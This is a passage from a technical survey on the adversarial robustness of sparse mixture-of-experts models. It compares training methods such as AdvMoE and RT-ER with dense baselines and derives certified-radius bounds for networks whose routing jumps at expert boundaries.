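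An attack can't switch experts when the expert is fixed, so switching may account for part of the complete model's disadvantage. But the router may also send images to weaker experts even without an attack. This balancing loss had allowed the router to concentrate on a few experts, which therefore received most of the adversarial training. The comparison also favors the fixed experts, because the researchers identified the best ones from their scores under attack.

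Ma and colleagues directly compared free and frozen routing in a language model, but the routing changes came from rounding errors, not an attacker. Among the vision models, V-MoE would be the most informative to test this way, because its comparison with dense baselines is the main evidence that sparse models resist attack well. Puigcerver and colleagues never directly attacked its choice of experts. Such an attack could lower V-MoE's robust accuracy, but the dense models have no router to attack.

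## Does adversarial training work as well on a model with a router?

It depends on how the model is built and where training starts. Chen and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training left every convolutional MoE model they tested less robust than a dense network the size of a single expert path. A modified procedure made the MoE models about as robust as a full-sized dense network. Ordinary adversarial training has worked better on vision transformers and on convolutional networks with only one or a few MoE layers.

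### Why joint training can fail

Ordinary adversarial training updates all the weights at once. In an MoE model, the router learns which expert handles attacked images best while the experts learn to handle the images the router sends them. Because both are updated in the same step, each has to adapt to the other while the other is changing.

Suppose an attack switches an image from expert 1 to expert 2, which misclassifies it. The router could learn to keep the image with expert 1, or expert 2 could learn to classify it correctly. If both happen, expert 2 has adapted to an image it will no longer receive, which may have made it worse on the images it still gets.

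A toy calculation shows how two corrections can fail when made at the same time. Two numbers, a and b, both start at 0 and should add up to 1. If we adjust both at once, each by the whole error, both become 1 and the sum is 2. The next adjustment returns both to 0, and the cycle repeats forever. If we adjust them in turn, a moves to 1 and b needs no change. Real training takes much smaller steps and does not oscillate so neatly.

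The router also gets no gradients from the experts it doesn't select, so it can learn that the expert it selected did badly on an attacked image, but not whether another would have done better.

Zhang and colleagues used ordinary adversarial training to train the router and experts of a four-expert CIFAR-10 model together. Between epochs 80 and 90, the model's clean accuracy dropped by more than 20 points and its robust accuracy by more than 10. They attribute both drops to the router switching attacked images to an expert that training had left weak.

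### AdvMoE takes turns

Chen and colleagues call their alternative AdvMoE. Write φ for the routers' weights, ψ for all the others and ℓ for the adversarial training loss. The aim is to

minimise over ψ the loss ℓ(ψ, φ*(ψ)), where φ*(ψ) is the φ that minimises ℓ(ψ, φ).

The experts are therefore trained on the assumption that the routers will adjust to them. Finding the best routers for every possible set of experts would be far too expensive, so the algorithm approximates this by alternating:

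1. Draw two different random batches of training images.
2. Keep ψ fixed, attack the current model on one batch with PGD, and update the routers to reduce the loss.
3. Keep φ fixed, attack the updated model on the other batch, and update the experts and the rest of the network.
4. Repeat with new batches.

The loss comes from TRADES, a common form of adversarial training. It adds the ordinary classification loss on the clean image to a penalty for any change in the model's predictions under attack:

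ℓ(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(f(x), f(x + δ)).

Here KL is the KL divergence and λ sets the balance between the two parts. The training attacks used only two PGD steps. AdvMoE takes about twice as much computation to train as the ordinary method because each round needs two attacks and two backward passes. Each weight still gets one update per round, so the results below don't simply reflect more updates.

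Each MoE layer in these models has two experts, each with half the layer's channels. The computation in a convolution is proportional to its input channels times its output channels, so halving both cuts it to about a quarter. Chen and colleagues compared the models with two dense baselines. The small one is the size of a single expert path. The full one is the network they divided into experts, so it stores roughly as many weights as the MoE model and uses all of them. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, with compute in billions of operations per image.

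| Model and training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dense, ordinary adversarial training | 82.99% | 50.13% | 44.72% | 0.54 |
| Small dense, ordinary adversarial training | 80.18% | 48.12% | 42.24% | 0.14 |
| MoE, ordinary adversarial training | 78.84% | 45.57% | 40.42% | 0.15 |
| MoE, AdvMoE | 80.15% | 51.83% | 45.13% | 0.15 |

With ordinary adversarial training, the MoE model did worse than the small dense network in all twelve combinations of dataset and network tested, by 1.2 to 5.6 points under PGD. The problem is in the training rather than the architecture. A router that always chose the same experts would make the MoE model much like the small dense network, but training failed to find a solution at least that good.

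AdvMoE's advantage over the small network is the clearest evidence here that experts can help. The two models have almost the same clean accuracy and use almost the same compute, but AdvMoE's accuracy under AutoAttack is 2.9 points higher. In the other three combinations tested with AutoAttack, it leads by 1.2 to 1.8 points.

Against the full dense network, the result is closer to a tie. Chen and colleagues report improvements of 1 to 4 points in most cases under PGD, but the lead shrinks to between 0.1 and 0.8 points under AutoAttack.

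| Dataset and network | AdvMoE's lead over full dense, PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

When the researchers trained with ten-step attacks instead of two-step ones, the leads on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack were only 0.15 and 0.24 points. The first is no larger than the standard deviation between runs of the dense network.

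AdvMoE also scored lower than the full dense network in three of the twelve combinations under PGD. On ImageNet with ResNet-18, it scored 43.32% and the dense network 44.64%. On CIFAR-10 with DenseNet, another convolutional design, it trailed by 4.6 points. Even a tie is useful, because AdvMoE needs 72% less computation per image than the full ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 67% less than the full WideResNet.

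These leads are small enough that an attack aimed at the router, like the joint attack on the video model, could reverse them. Chen and colleagues did not try such an attack on AdvMoE.

The number and size of the experts also matter. AdvMoE could clearly beat the full dense ResNet-18 with fewer than eight experts that each had 50% to 90% of the channels, but it did much worse than the dense model with eight or more experts that each had less than half. Narrow experts have little capacity to learn robust features, and adding experts increases the number of possible paths through the model. Two experts in each of 16 layers already give 65,536 paths, and training can cover only some of them.

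Other groups have rerun AdvMoE, and their results conflict. In Zhang and colleagues' model with four complete networks, AdvMoE reached 44.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 38.9% for joint training with TRADES. But its accuracy on clean inputs was seven points lower, so part of the gain may reflect the usual tradeoff between accuracy and robustness.

*Divided We Fall* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2025) reports that AdvMoE kept 44.0% accuracy under 50-step PGD, while an adversarially trained dense ResNet-18 kept 58.3%. We should give this comparison little weight, because an undefended ResNet-18 kept 37% in the same test, when a working attack should have left it close to zero. The paper's own defence scored 64.4%, but it runs nine complete networks on every image, so it is not sparse and uses about nine times the compute of the dense baseline.

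### A single late MoE layer

*Robust Experts* reports that ordinary adversarial training works on convolutional MoE models, which seems to contradict Chen and colleagues. The researchers put MoE layers into ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, trained the models on CIFAR-100 with seven-step PGD, and tested them with 20-step PGD and AutoPGD. Each expert was a full-sized copy of a residual block or convolutional layer, so each MoE model stored more weights than the dense baseline.

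The most reliable gains came from replacing only the second block in the last stage of ResNet-18 with an MoE block. That version had higher clean and robust accuracy than the dense network. Adding a second MoE block did not consistently help and sometimes lowered clean accuracy. Running two experts worked better than running one, but it also required more computation than the baseline.

Robust accuracy rose with the number of experts up to about eight, then declined. The researchers suggest that with more experts, each one receives too little training data. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images in 100 classes. If each image went to one of 32 experts and all experts were used equally, each would see about 1,560 images, or 16 per class.

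The router often used its eight experts unevenly. Even with the balancing penalty from *Switch Transformers*, it sent most images to very few of them. A different penalty, which discourages low entropy in the average use of the experts over a batch, kept several experts active and usually made the model more robust.

The single experts that beat the complete model in the previous section came from these collapsed models. Their lead over the dense ResNet-18 can't come from extra capacity, because a ResNet-18 with one fixed expert has the same architecture as the dense baseline.

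The baseline in *Robust Experts* may have been poorly trained. The best experts scored 25%, 7.5 points above the baseline, which puts the baseline at about 17.5%. Chen and colleagues' dense ResNet-18 scored 27.2% under PGD on the same dataset. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different training losses and attacks, but it casts some doubt on how much the MoE layers added. *Robust Experts* also has no AutoAttack results, and most of AdvMoE's lead disappeared under AutoAttack.

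### Preparing the experts for a switch

If switching is dangerous because the next expert may be weak, developers can strengthen that expert in advance. Zhang and colleagues do this with a method called RT-ER. For a model that runs one expert, it minimises

ℓ(F(x + δ), y) + β · KL(f₂(x + δ), f₂(x)),

where F is the whole model, δ the perturbation found by the attack and f₂ the expert that the router ranks second on the attacked image. The added term rewards this expert for giving the same answer with and without the attack, although it isn't currently in use. The method trains only one additional expert per image, and a deployed model costs no more to run. (The paper's appendix writes the term as a sum over all the experts, so it is unclear which version produced the results.)

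Compared with ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, RT-ER raised accuracy under PGD from 53.7% to 69.1%, lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points, and made training much steadier. The balance β has to be tuned carefully, because raising it from 6 to 9 reduced the model's accuracy to chance.

The PGD figures overstate robustness, since RT-ER's figure fell to 54.4% under AutoAttack. That is still ten points above AdvMoE in the same experiment. But Zhang and colleagues compared RT-ER only with other ways of training an MoE model, not with a dense ResNet-18 trained on the same recipe, so we can't tell whether the router and extra experts helped.

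They also tried to recover the clean accuracy that adversarial training costs. Their dual model adds the outputs of an ordinary MoE model and a robust one:

F(x) = (1 − α) · F_standard(x) + α · F_robust(x).

With α = 0.7, the robust model contributes 70% of the output. The two models can be trained separately or together. Joint training alternates between updating the robust model with RT-ER under attack and updating both models to classify clean images correctly as a pair. The next section examines the paper's certified radius for the combination.

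The following CIFAR-10 results are all under AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues attacked each complete model and its parts, applying every perturbation to the complete model's input. The lowest score is again the best estimate of robustness.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Attack on the complete model | Lowest score, including attacks on parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoE, joint TRADES | 83.8% | 38.9% | 38.9% |
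| MoE, AdvMoE | 76.8% | 44.2% | 44.2% |
| MoE, RT-ER | 75.9% | 54.4% | 54.4% |
| Dual model, trained separately | 89.8% | 33.6% | 14.3% |
| Dual model, trained together | 92.3% | 54.6% | 45.6% |

The jointly trained dual model appears to have both the clean accuracy of an ordinary model and the robustness of RT-ER, but its accuracy fell to 45.6% under perturbations computed against its standard half alone. That loss of robustness would still be worth accepting for 16 points of clean accuracy, but the dual model runs two MoE models on every image, and the paper does not compare it with a pair of dense models.

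Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, exclude weak experts before training begins. They wanted one model to resist attacks under the ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ norms, where the ℓ₁ norm adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes. An expert specialised in resisting ℓ₁ attacks would weaken the model if an ℓ∞ attack could steer images to it. They admit only experts whose accuracy under their worst norm is within two percentage points of the best candidate's.

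The candidates come from a curve in weight space. One end is a network adversarially trained against ℓ₁ attacks, and the other is a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Further training makes the networks in between robust too. Zhang and Wang pick four networks from the curve, the best on clean images and the best under each norm, and use their weights as experts in the three layers most sensitive to attack. They then train the routers and experts together and keep all other layers fixed.

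This joint training worked on both a convolutional network and a small vision transformer. The share of images that survived AutoAttack under all three norms was higher for the MoE models than for the better of two dense training methods, by 2.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.1 points on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy was also 2.7 points higher than that of the more accurate dense method.

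Unprepared experts may be a problem even without an attack. Teng, Li and Wen (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, argue that routers in language models send some tokens to experts with too little training for them. Their method gives more weight to experts with high losses and strengthens plausible alternatives to the router's first choice. In a model with 10.3 billion parameters, it raised the average score on seven ordinary tasks from 0.663 to 0.677, but they did not test it against attacks.

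### Hardening the router in a vision transformer

Stabilising the router itself is the other obvious approach. The loss that Kada and colleagues designed for V-MoE, which rewards the router for treating two altered copies of an image alike, works through a table of expert choices. For n experts, let r₁ and r₂ be the router's softmax outputs for matching patches in the two copies. The loss computes

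S = n · average of r₁r₂ᵀ over all matching patches

and pushes S towards the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

With two experts, the router reaches this target if it gives one expert all the weight for each patch, chooses the same expert in both copies and uses the experts equally often. If it always chooses expert 1, the diagonal entries are 2 and 0. If it always gives both experts a weight of 0.5, all four entries are 0.5. The loss penalises both cases, so the router can't minimise it by giving the same output for every patch.

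Kada and colleagues tested a small V-MoE with eight experts, two of which process each patch. After random cropping and similar changes to ImageNet images, the top expert stayed the same for 75.8% of patches with the new loss and 63.0% without it. Both chosen experts stayed the same, in either order, for 59.0% of patches with the loss and 45.4% without it.

The router's confidence, measured by its average weight for the top expert, also rose from 0.76 to 0.88. This is weaker evidence of stability than the match rates, which count actual changes of expert. Doubling all the router's vectors would also raise its confidence, but it wouldn't move the routing boundaries, because the score gaps and the norms they are divided by in the distance formula would both double.

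None of these tests involved an attacker, and stability under random changes doesn't imply stability under targeted ones. Replacing one of the two random copies with an attacked copy would turn the method into a form of adversarial training. The defence for video models in the previous section includes a similar step, but its router chooses one expert per clip, not per patch.

### Why do convolutional networks and transformers differ?

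Puigcerver and colleagues found that adversarial fine-tuning left V-MoE with fewer errors under attack than its smaller dense counterpart, but the same general method failed on Chen and colleagues' convolutional models. Chen and colleagues provide the best comparison of convolutional and transformer models because they also tested AdvMoE on a small vision transformer on ImageNet. AdvMoE scored 45.9% under PGD, compared with 44.6% for ordinary joint adversarial training of the same MoE model. The corresponding gap on ResNet-18 was 7.8 points. Joint training therefore seems to do much less damage in the transformer, but the researchers did not report results for a dense transformer, so it is unclear whether it did any.

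Convolution itself doesn't explain the failure, because joint training succeeded in two of the convolutional cases below.

| Study | Network | MoE layers | Starting weights | Joint adversarial training compared with dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Convolutional | Throughout | From scratch | Worse than the small dense network |
| *Robust Experts* | Convolutional | One, near the end | From scratch | Better |
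| Zhang and Wang | Convolutional and transformer | Three | Adversarially trained | Better |
| Puigcerver and colleagues | Transformer | Every second block | Pre-trained on 300 million images | Better than the small dense network |

The number of routers is one likely cause. With a single late MoE layer, all images share most of the network, and that shared part trains as it would in a dense model. In Chen and colleagues' networks, a change in an early router also changes the input to every later router.

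Starting weights probably matter too. Experts that already classify images well are less likely to fail when the router switches to them. Zhang and colleagues found that training fluctuated less with pre-trained transformer experts than with ResNet-18 experts trained from scratch. They credit the pre-training, but they also changed the architecture and the dataset.

The experts also differ in size. V-MoE and the models in *Robust Experts* add full-sized experts to a dense design, whereas Chen and colleagues divide an existing layer in two. But their small dense baseline is just as narrow, so narrow experts alone can't explain why the MoE model did worse than it.

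Transformers also route each patch separately. If an image has 144 patches and each patch goes to two experts, the experts in a layer get 288 training examples from that image, while a convolutional router that picks one expert per image gives them one. A bad routing choice for one patch affects only a small part of the image. Per-patch routing could explain the steadier training and the smaller gap between ordinary training and AdvMoE, but none of these studies tested this by making a transformer route whole images.

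None of them varied the number of routers or the starting weights while keeping the rest of Chen and colleagues' set-up fixed. Starting their MoE model from an adversarially trained dense ResNet-18 would be a test that takes fairly little compute. If ordinary joint training then matched AdvMoE, the original failure would have come mainly from weak experts early in training, and developers could avoid it without the extra compute that alternating updates require.

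## Can Lipschitz bounds certify a network that jumps?

A Lipschitz bound alone can't certify a network that jumps, because a function with jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant. It can still give a guarantee if we also know how far the input is from the nearest routing boundary, or how large the jumps can be. Both are fairly easy to calculate for a single MoE layer. With many layers, the guarantees become very small or require a lot of compute, and replacing the jump with a continuous transition helps less than one might expect.

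### The basic certificate

The guarantee described earlier used the Lipschitz constant of each class score. Here it is simpler to let L be the constant of the margin m(x), the correct class's score minus the highest other score. An attacker who changes the input by δ can lower the margin by at most L‖δ‖, so

m(x + δ) ≥ m(x) − L‖δ‖.

The label cannot change while the right-hand side is positive, which holds for every perturbation shorter than the certified radius, m(x)/L. With a margin of 2 and L = 4, the radius is 0.5.

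In *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023) write the denominator as the sum of the two competing scores' Lipschitz constants. If each constant is 2, the correct class's score can fall by 2 per unit of distance while its rival's rises by 2, which again gives L = 4.

Suppose the margin drops by 0.54 at a routing boundary, as calculated earlier for a layer with three experts. Two inputs on opposite sides of the boundary can be arbitrarily close while their margins still differ by about 0.54, so L is infinite and m/L is zero. Since L is one number for the whole input space, a single jump removes the certificate for every input, even those far from any boundary.

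We need more detail about the layer to recover a certificate. In the following example, the margin at the input is 2, L is 4 inside each cell, the nearest routing boundary is 0.05 away, and crossing a boundary lowers the margin by at most 0.54.

### Staying inside one cell

The simplest repair is to certify only perturbations that are too small to change the routing, since the layer has no jumps inside a cell. Bai and colleagues show that their certificate also works with a local Lipschitz constant, which describes the function only within a ball around the input, as long as the certified radius does not extend beyond that ball. If r is the distance to the nearest boundary, the certified radius is

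min(m/L, r) = min(0.5, 0.05) = 0.05.

The boundary reduces the guarantee to a tenth of what it would otherwise be. The guarantee is also pessimistic, because it counts every switch as a failure even if the new experts would give the same label.

In a deep model, this method requires every routing decision to stay the same, so the decision closest to a boundary determines the radius. Rounding differences alone changed at least one routing decision for 94% of tokens in the language model that Ma and colleagues examined. A certificate that allows no routing changes would be practically useless for such a model.

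The local constant also has to be a true upper limit. Bai and colleagues mention that researchers can estimate it with a PGD-like search, but this search follows gradients and can miss a jump. For an MoE model, the estimate is safe only if a separate calculation shows that no boundary lies inside the ball.

Certifying routing works better when a model makes only one routing choice. *Certify or Predict* (Müller, Balunovic and Vechev, 2021) describes such a model, in which a selector sends each image either to a network with robustness guarantees or to a more accurate network without them. Certifying the whole model requires certifying both the selector and the network with guarantees.

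*Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) extended this design to ImageNet, using certificates based on random sampling. The certified radius is the smaller of the selector's radius and the chosen network's. When the selector's choice is too uncertain, the model returns a class only if both networks predict it, and otherwise abstains.

With one setting of the selector, the model classified 80.0% of clean images correctly, and 28.2% correctly with a certified ℓ₂ radius of at least 1.0. The guaranteed network alone, a dense ResNet-50, had 57.2% clean accuracy and 42.2% certified accuracy at the same radius. Adding the selector therefore raised clean accuracy by about 23 points and lowered certified accuracy by 14.

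Most of that loss arose because the selector chose the guaranteed network for only 45.0% of images, not because its selection was unstable. It provably kept that choice at a radius of 1.0 for 31.8% of all images. A network with a hard switch can therefore have a useful certificate, at least when there is one switch per image and its designers build it to be stable. A large MoE model makes thousands of routing choices, and ordinary training does not keep them away from decision boundaries.

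### Allowing for a few crossings

A less pessimistic certificate lets the attacker change the experts but subtracts the damage in advance. Move in a straight line from x to x + δ. Inside the cells, the margin falls by at most L‖δ‖ in total, and at each boundary it falls by at most J, the largest possible jump. If the line crosses at most c boundaries, then

m(x + δ) ≥ m(x) − L‖δ‖ − cJ,

and the certified radius is (m − cJ)/L. This is a hand derivation for a single layer, not a certifier that anyone has tested on a trained model.

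| Boundaries within reach | Margin left after the jumps | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.365 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.095 |
| 4 | None | None |

With one crossing, the radius is about seven times the 0.05 obtained by staying inside the cell. With four crossings, the bound gives no certified radius, but the radius of 0.05 still holds.

The number of crossings depends on the radius, so we have to find the two together. Suppose the second-nearest boundary is 0.2 away and the third is 0.4 away. Assuming one crossing gives a radius of 0.365, which is too optimistic because an attacker with that budget could reach two boundaries. Assuming two crossings gives a radius of 0.23, and the certificate is valid because the third boundary is out of reach.

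Counting is straightforward for a linear router because a straight line crosses the boundary between any two experts at most once. The count must include pairs in which neither expert runs at x, because expert 3 might replace expert 2 partway along the line and expert 4 might then replace expert 3.

J must bound the jump at every boundary within reach, not just the nearest. If the layer applies the softmax only to the chosen experts, the outgoing expert has the lowest score of the k that run, so its gate weight is at most 1/k. If the outputs of any two experts differ by at most D, then J ≤ D/k. With D = 2, the radius for one crossing is 0.44 if k = 8 and 0.25 if k = 2, but if k = 1, a single jump could use up the whole margin. Running more experts per input therefore strengthens this certificate if the number of boundaries within reach stays the same, but that number may also rise.

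Depth makes the bound much worse, because a jump in one layer is a large perturbation to the next. Let Dₗ be the largest possible change in the output of layer l. Then

Dₗ ≤ LₗDₗ₋₁ + cₗJₗ,

where cₗ is the number of boundaries that a change of size Dₗ₋₁ can cross. Suppose the example has two layers, each with L = 4, and the second one produces the margin. Without routing changes, a perturbation of 0.05 could change the margin by at most 4 × 4 × 0.05 = 0.8, so the label would be safe. If the same perturbation just crosses a boundary in the first layer, that layer's output can change by 4 × 0.05 + 0.54 = 0.74. The second layer can stretch this to 2.96, which exceeds the margin of 2 even before we count any switches in the second layer.

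The bound is always calculated for a jump in the worst direction. The true change may be much smaller, because the jump's actual direction might hardly affect the second layer.

### Covering every set of experts within reach

A verifier could list every set of experts that the router might choose within the perturbation limit and check the margin for each. Suppose the router can choose only two sets in the single-layer example. The usual set has a margin of 2 at the clean input, and the alternative would have a margin of 1.7 if the router used it there. If L = 4 holds for both, neither can mislabel the input under a perturbation smaller than 1.7/4 = 0.425. This is better than the 0.365 from allowing for one crossing, because the verifier calculates the other set's margin instead of subtracting the largest possible jump.

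Interval bound propagation is a simple way to do such checks. As *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) describes it, the method starts with the range of values each input coordinate can take and calculates a range for each coordinate after every layer. The label is certain if every point in the final ranges gives the correct class.

For an MoE layer, the verifier would first calculate ranges for the router scores. In the layer with scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.9 and k = 2, suppose a perturbation can move each score by up to 0.1. Expert 1 always runs, but the ranges for experts 2 and 3 overlap, so either could take the second place. The verifier would then calculate the output ranges for both possible pairs of experts and require the correct label in each case.

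Interval bounds can fail to certify a robust network. In a two-layer example from *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, the quantity that must stay below zero never exceeds −0.3, but the interval method's upper bound is 0.6. The error grows because the method treats each layer's coordinates as if they could vary independently.

Routers can make this problem worse when two experts have nearly identical router vectors. The two scores then rise and fall together, so the attacker can hardly change the gap between them. Separate ranges for the scores would still overlap, and the verifier would include switches that are impossible. It can avoid this by calculating the range of each gap directly.

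The number of cases grows very quickly. Suppose that in a layer like Kimi K3's, which runs 16 of 896 experts, 12 places are certain and eight experts compete for the other four. That leaves 70 possible sets of experts for one token in one layer. The image model makes 1,176 routing decisions per picture, and if a tenth of them could each go two ways, there would be about 3 × 10³⁵ combinations.

Dense networks have a similar problem. Many use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so a verifier may have to consider each unit both on and off. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the leading solution, branch and bound, in which the verifier splits a problem into smaller ones only as needed. A verifier could split an MoE problem in the same way, according to which experts run. Each choice of experts also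 restricts the layer's input to one cell, which would tighten the remaining bounds.

But a routing switch is harder to approximate than a ReLU unit. A ReLU unit's output is continuous where it turns on, so a single bound covering both cases becomes more accurate as the perturbation shrinks. At a routing boundary, such a bound has to span the whole jump of 0.54, however small the perturbation is. If the verifier merges the cases to save time, it passes that range to the next layer, where more experts may then appear reachable.

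Researchers have started to verify networks with branches. *Bridging Efficiency and Safety* (Elboher, Raviv and colleagues, 2025) studies networks with early exits, which can return an answer from an intermediate layer to save computation. Like sparse mixture-of-experts models, these networks follow different paths for different inputs, but a network with four exits has only four paths.

For MoE models, *CertMoE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) classifies existing interval, abstraction-based and solver-based certification methods as unable to handle changing computation paths or scale to large language models. The paper presents its method as the first certifier for MoE language models that takes routing into account. The method certifies that the router's choices stay within a larger pool of experts, then certifies the network restricted to that pool. Its guarantees are probabilistic because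 it relies on random sampling.

A pool could also simplify an exact check if the experts are complete classifiers whose gate weights add up to one. The model's margin over any other class is then a weighted average of the experts' margins over that class. If every expert in the pool keeps the correct label for every perturbation within the limit, so does every possible mixture, and the verifier can check each expert once instead of checking every combination.

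But one weak expert in the pool is enough to prevent a certificate. In the example, if experts 1 and 2 each have a margin of 2 and expert 3 has a margin of about 0 near the boundary, the pool check fails, even though the mixture of experts 1 and 3 still has a margin of about 1.46. Training methods that strengthen experts the router might switch to, such as Zhang and colleagues' RT-ER, should make this kind of check more likely to succeed.

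### Making the router continuous

Designers can also remove the jumps from the model itself. The simplest way is to run every expert and weight the outputs with a softmax, but this gives up the savings in computation. Soft MoE instead mixes tokens before passing them to experts, and SMEAR merges the experts. Tran Huu and colleagues object that both methods break the causal structure text generation needs, in which a token may depend only on earlier ones.

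Even full softmax mixing does not always have a finite Lipschitz constant. Puigcerver and colleagues note that longer input vectors usually push the router's probabilities towards a single expert, so the router's contribution to the slope vanishes. However, if two experts have equal scores and the router has no bias terms, lengthening the input preserves the tie. If the experts are also linear, the difference between their outputs and the resulting slope both grow in proportion to the input's length. A finite bound therefore requires a limit on the inputs, which the fixed range of pixel values and the normalisation inside transformers usually provide.

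ReMoE replaces top-k selection and the softmax with ReLU gates, which keep the model sparse. An expert's gate weight is its score if that is positive and zero otherwise. An expert has zero weight when it enters or leaves, so the output does not jump. The number of experts per token varies, and a penalty during training controls the average. Tran Huu and colleagues point out that the gates need training from scratch, and that the initial phase takes nearly as much compute as training a dense model.

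Their own method changes an ordinary top-k router only near its boundaries. It adds a band of width d just below the k-th highest score, sₖ. An unchosen expert with a score s inside the band also runs, but with a reduced weight. Its position in the band is

u = (s − sₖ + d)/d,

which is 0 at the bottom and 1 at the cutoff. Before calculating the gate weights, the router multiplies the exponential of the expert's score by

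uᵃ / (uᵃ + (1 − u)ᵇ).

This multiplier rises continuously from 0 to 1, so experts fade in and out. The k chosen experts keep a multiplier of 1, and experts below the band don't run. During training, an extra loss narrows the band if the average number of experts running is above a target of k + 0.5 and widens it if the average is below.

A continuous router can still produce very steep changes. Suppose the transition spreads the example's jump of 0.54 evenly over a distance of 0.1. Switching experts then adds a slope of 5.4 to the slope of up to 4 inside the cells. This gives L = 9.4 and a certified radius of 0.21, which is less than the 0.365 from allowing for the jump directly. If the transition were only 0.01 wide, switching would add a slope of 54 and the radius would fall to 0.034, less than the distance to the boundary in the original model.

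The shape of the transition also affects the certified radius. With a = b = 1, the multiplier would rise in a straight line. Tran Huu and colleagues use a = 1 and b = 50, which they found worked well across their tests. With these values, the multiplier reaches 0.95 a tenth of the way across the band, and at its steepest it rises about 18 times as fast as the straight line. If the example's transition had this shape, L would be about 100 and the certified radius 0.02.

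Continuity alone therefore does not give a useful bound. With either kind of router, the guarantee would improve if the experts' outputs agreed near the boundary.

### Tests of continuous routers

Tran Huu and colleagues compared routers in a small language model with six MoE layers and 16 experts per layer. They trained it on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and tested it on clean text and on a version they call attacked. The table gives the test perplexity (lower is better), averaged over three training runs.

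| Router | Clean text | Attacked text | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary top-2 | 35.52 | 44.18 | 24.4% |
| ReMoE | 35.35 | 44.00 | 24.5% |
| Smoothed, about 2.5 experts on average | 34.35 | 42.85 | 24.7% |
| Smoothed during training, ordinary top-2 when tested | 34.62 | 43.18 | 24.7% |

The smoothed model has the lowest perplexity on both clean and attacked text. The attack raises its perplexity by 8.50 points, compared with 8.66 for the model with the ordinary router, a negligible difference given the variation between runs. In percentage terms, the smoothed model's increase is slightly larger. Smoothing seems to have improved the language model overall without making it more resistant to this attack.

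The model in the last row supports this interpretation. The researchers gradually removed its smoothing during training, so its routing jumps again at test time. Its perplexity still rises by the same percentage as the fully smoothed model's. They suggest that smoothing makes training easier. Part of the gain on clean text comes from running more experts. In a separate comparison, a smoothed model running 4.5 experts on average had a perplexity of 33.30, compared with 33.88 for a hard router running four and 33.41 for one running five.

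The attack is also very weak. It replaces a random 2.5% of the words with "AAA", without searching for the words that would do the most damage or for replacements that would change the routing. Replacing a whole word also changes the model's input a lot, so a narrow band around each boundary would probably not help much against it. A better test would perturb the token vectors slightly, toward a routing boundary.

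Results on images are no more conclusive about attacks. On DomainBed, a set of benchmarks that test classifiers on kinds of images missing from their training data, the smoothed model averaged 67.4% accuracy, compared with 66.8% for the ordinary top-k model. Soft MoE scored 65.7% although its routing is continuous. None of these experiments included a dense baseline, so they don't show whether a continuous router would make an MoE model as robust as a dense one.

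### The certified bound for a dual model

Zhang and colleagues derived a Lipschitz certificate for their dual model, which adds the outputs of an ordinary MoE model and a robust one. Let α be the robust model's share, at least one half, and let F_y and F_k be the probabilities that the robust model gives to the correct class y and another class k. For expert i of the robust model, aᵢ is the gate weight at the clean input, rᵢ is the Lipschitz constant of that gate weight, and Lᵢy and Lᵢk are the constants of the expert's two class scores. The certified radius is

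min over k ≠ y of [α(F_y − F_k) + α − 1] / [α Σᵢ (2rᵢ + aᵢ(Lᵢy + Lᵢk))].

The numerator comes from a theorem by Bai and colleagues about mixing any two classifiers. The ordinary model has weight 1 − α in the mixture, and probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so it can shift the result towards the wrong class by at most 1 − α. The mixture still picks the correct class if the robust model's lead for that class stays above (1 − α)/α, which is 0.43 when α = 0.7. This is realistic, since Bai and colleagues measured an average lead of 0.77 for an adversarially trained dense ResNet-18 on the attacked images it still classified correctly.

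The denominator is the difficult part for an MoE model. Suppose α = 0.7 and the robust model leads by 0.9. Suppose also that one of its four experts gets all the gate weight, and that each of that expert's class scores has a Lipschitz constant of 1. If the gate weights never changed, the radius would be 0.24. If each gate weight had a Lipschitz constant of 0.5, the radius would be 0.079, and with a constant of 5 it would be 0.011.

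Hard routing violates the assumption that these constants are finite. In a top-1 model, for example, one expert's gate weight jumps from 1 to 0 at a routing boundary, so rᵢ is infinite and the certified radius is zero. Zhang and colleagues used top-1 routing in their main experiments, so the theorem as stated gives those models no guarantee. In their experiments, they report accuracy under attack but no certified radii.

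Another problem with their theorem for a single MoE model is that the proof limits how far the correct class's score can fall, but not how far another class's score can rise at the same time. If each score can change by 2 per unit of distance and the margin is 2, this reasoning gives a radius of 1.0 instead of the correct 0.5. The dual-model bound avoids this error by including both scores.

The dual-model bound can still hold locally. If the chosen expert always has a gate weight of 1, the gate weights are constant inside a cell, so every rᵢ is zero there. The radius is then the smaller of 0.24 and the distance to the robust model's nearest routing boundary, so a boundary at 0.05 would again reduce it to 0.05.

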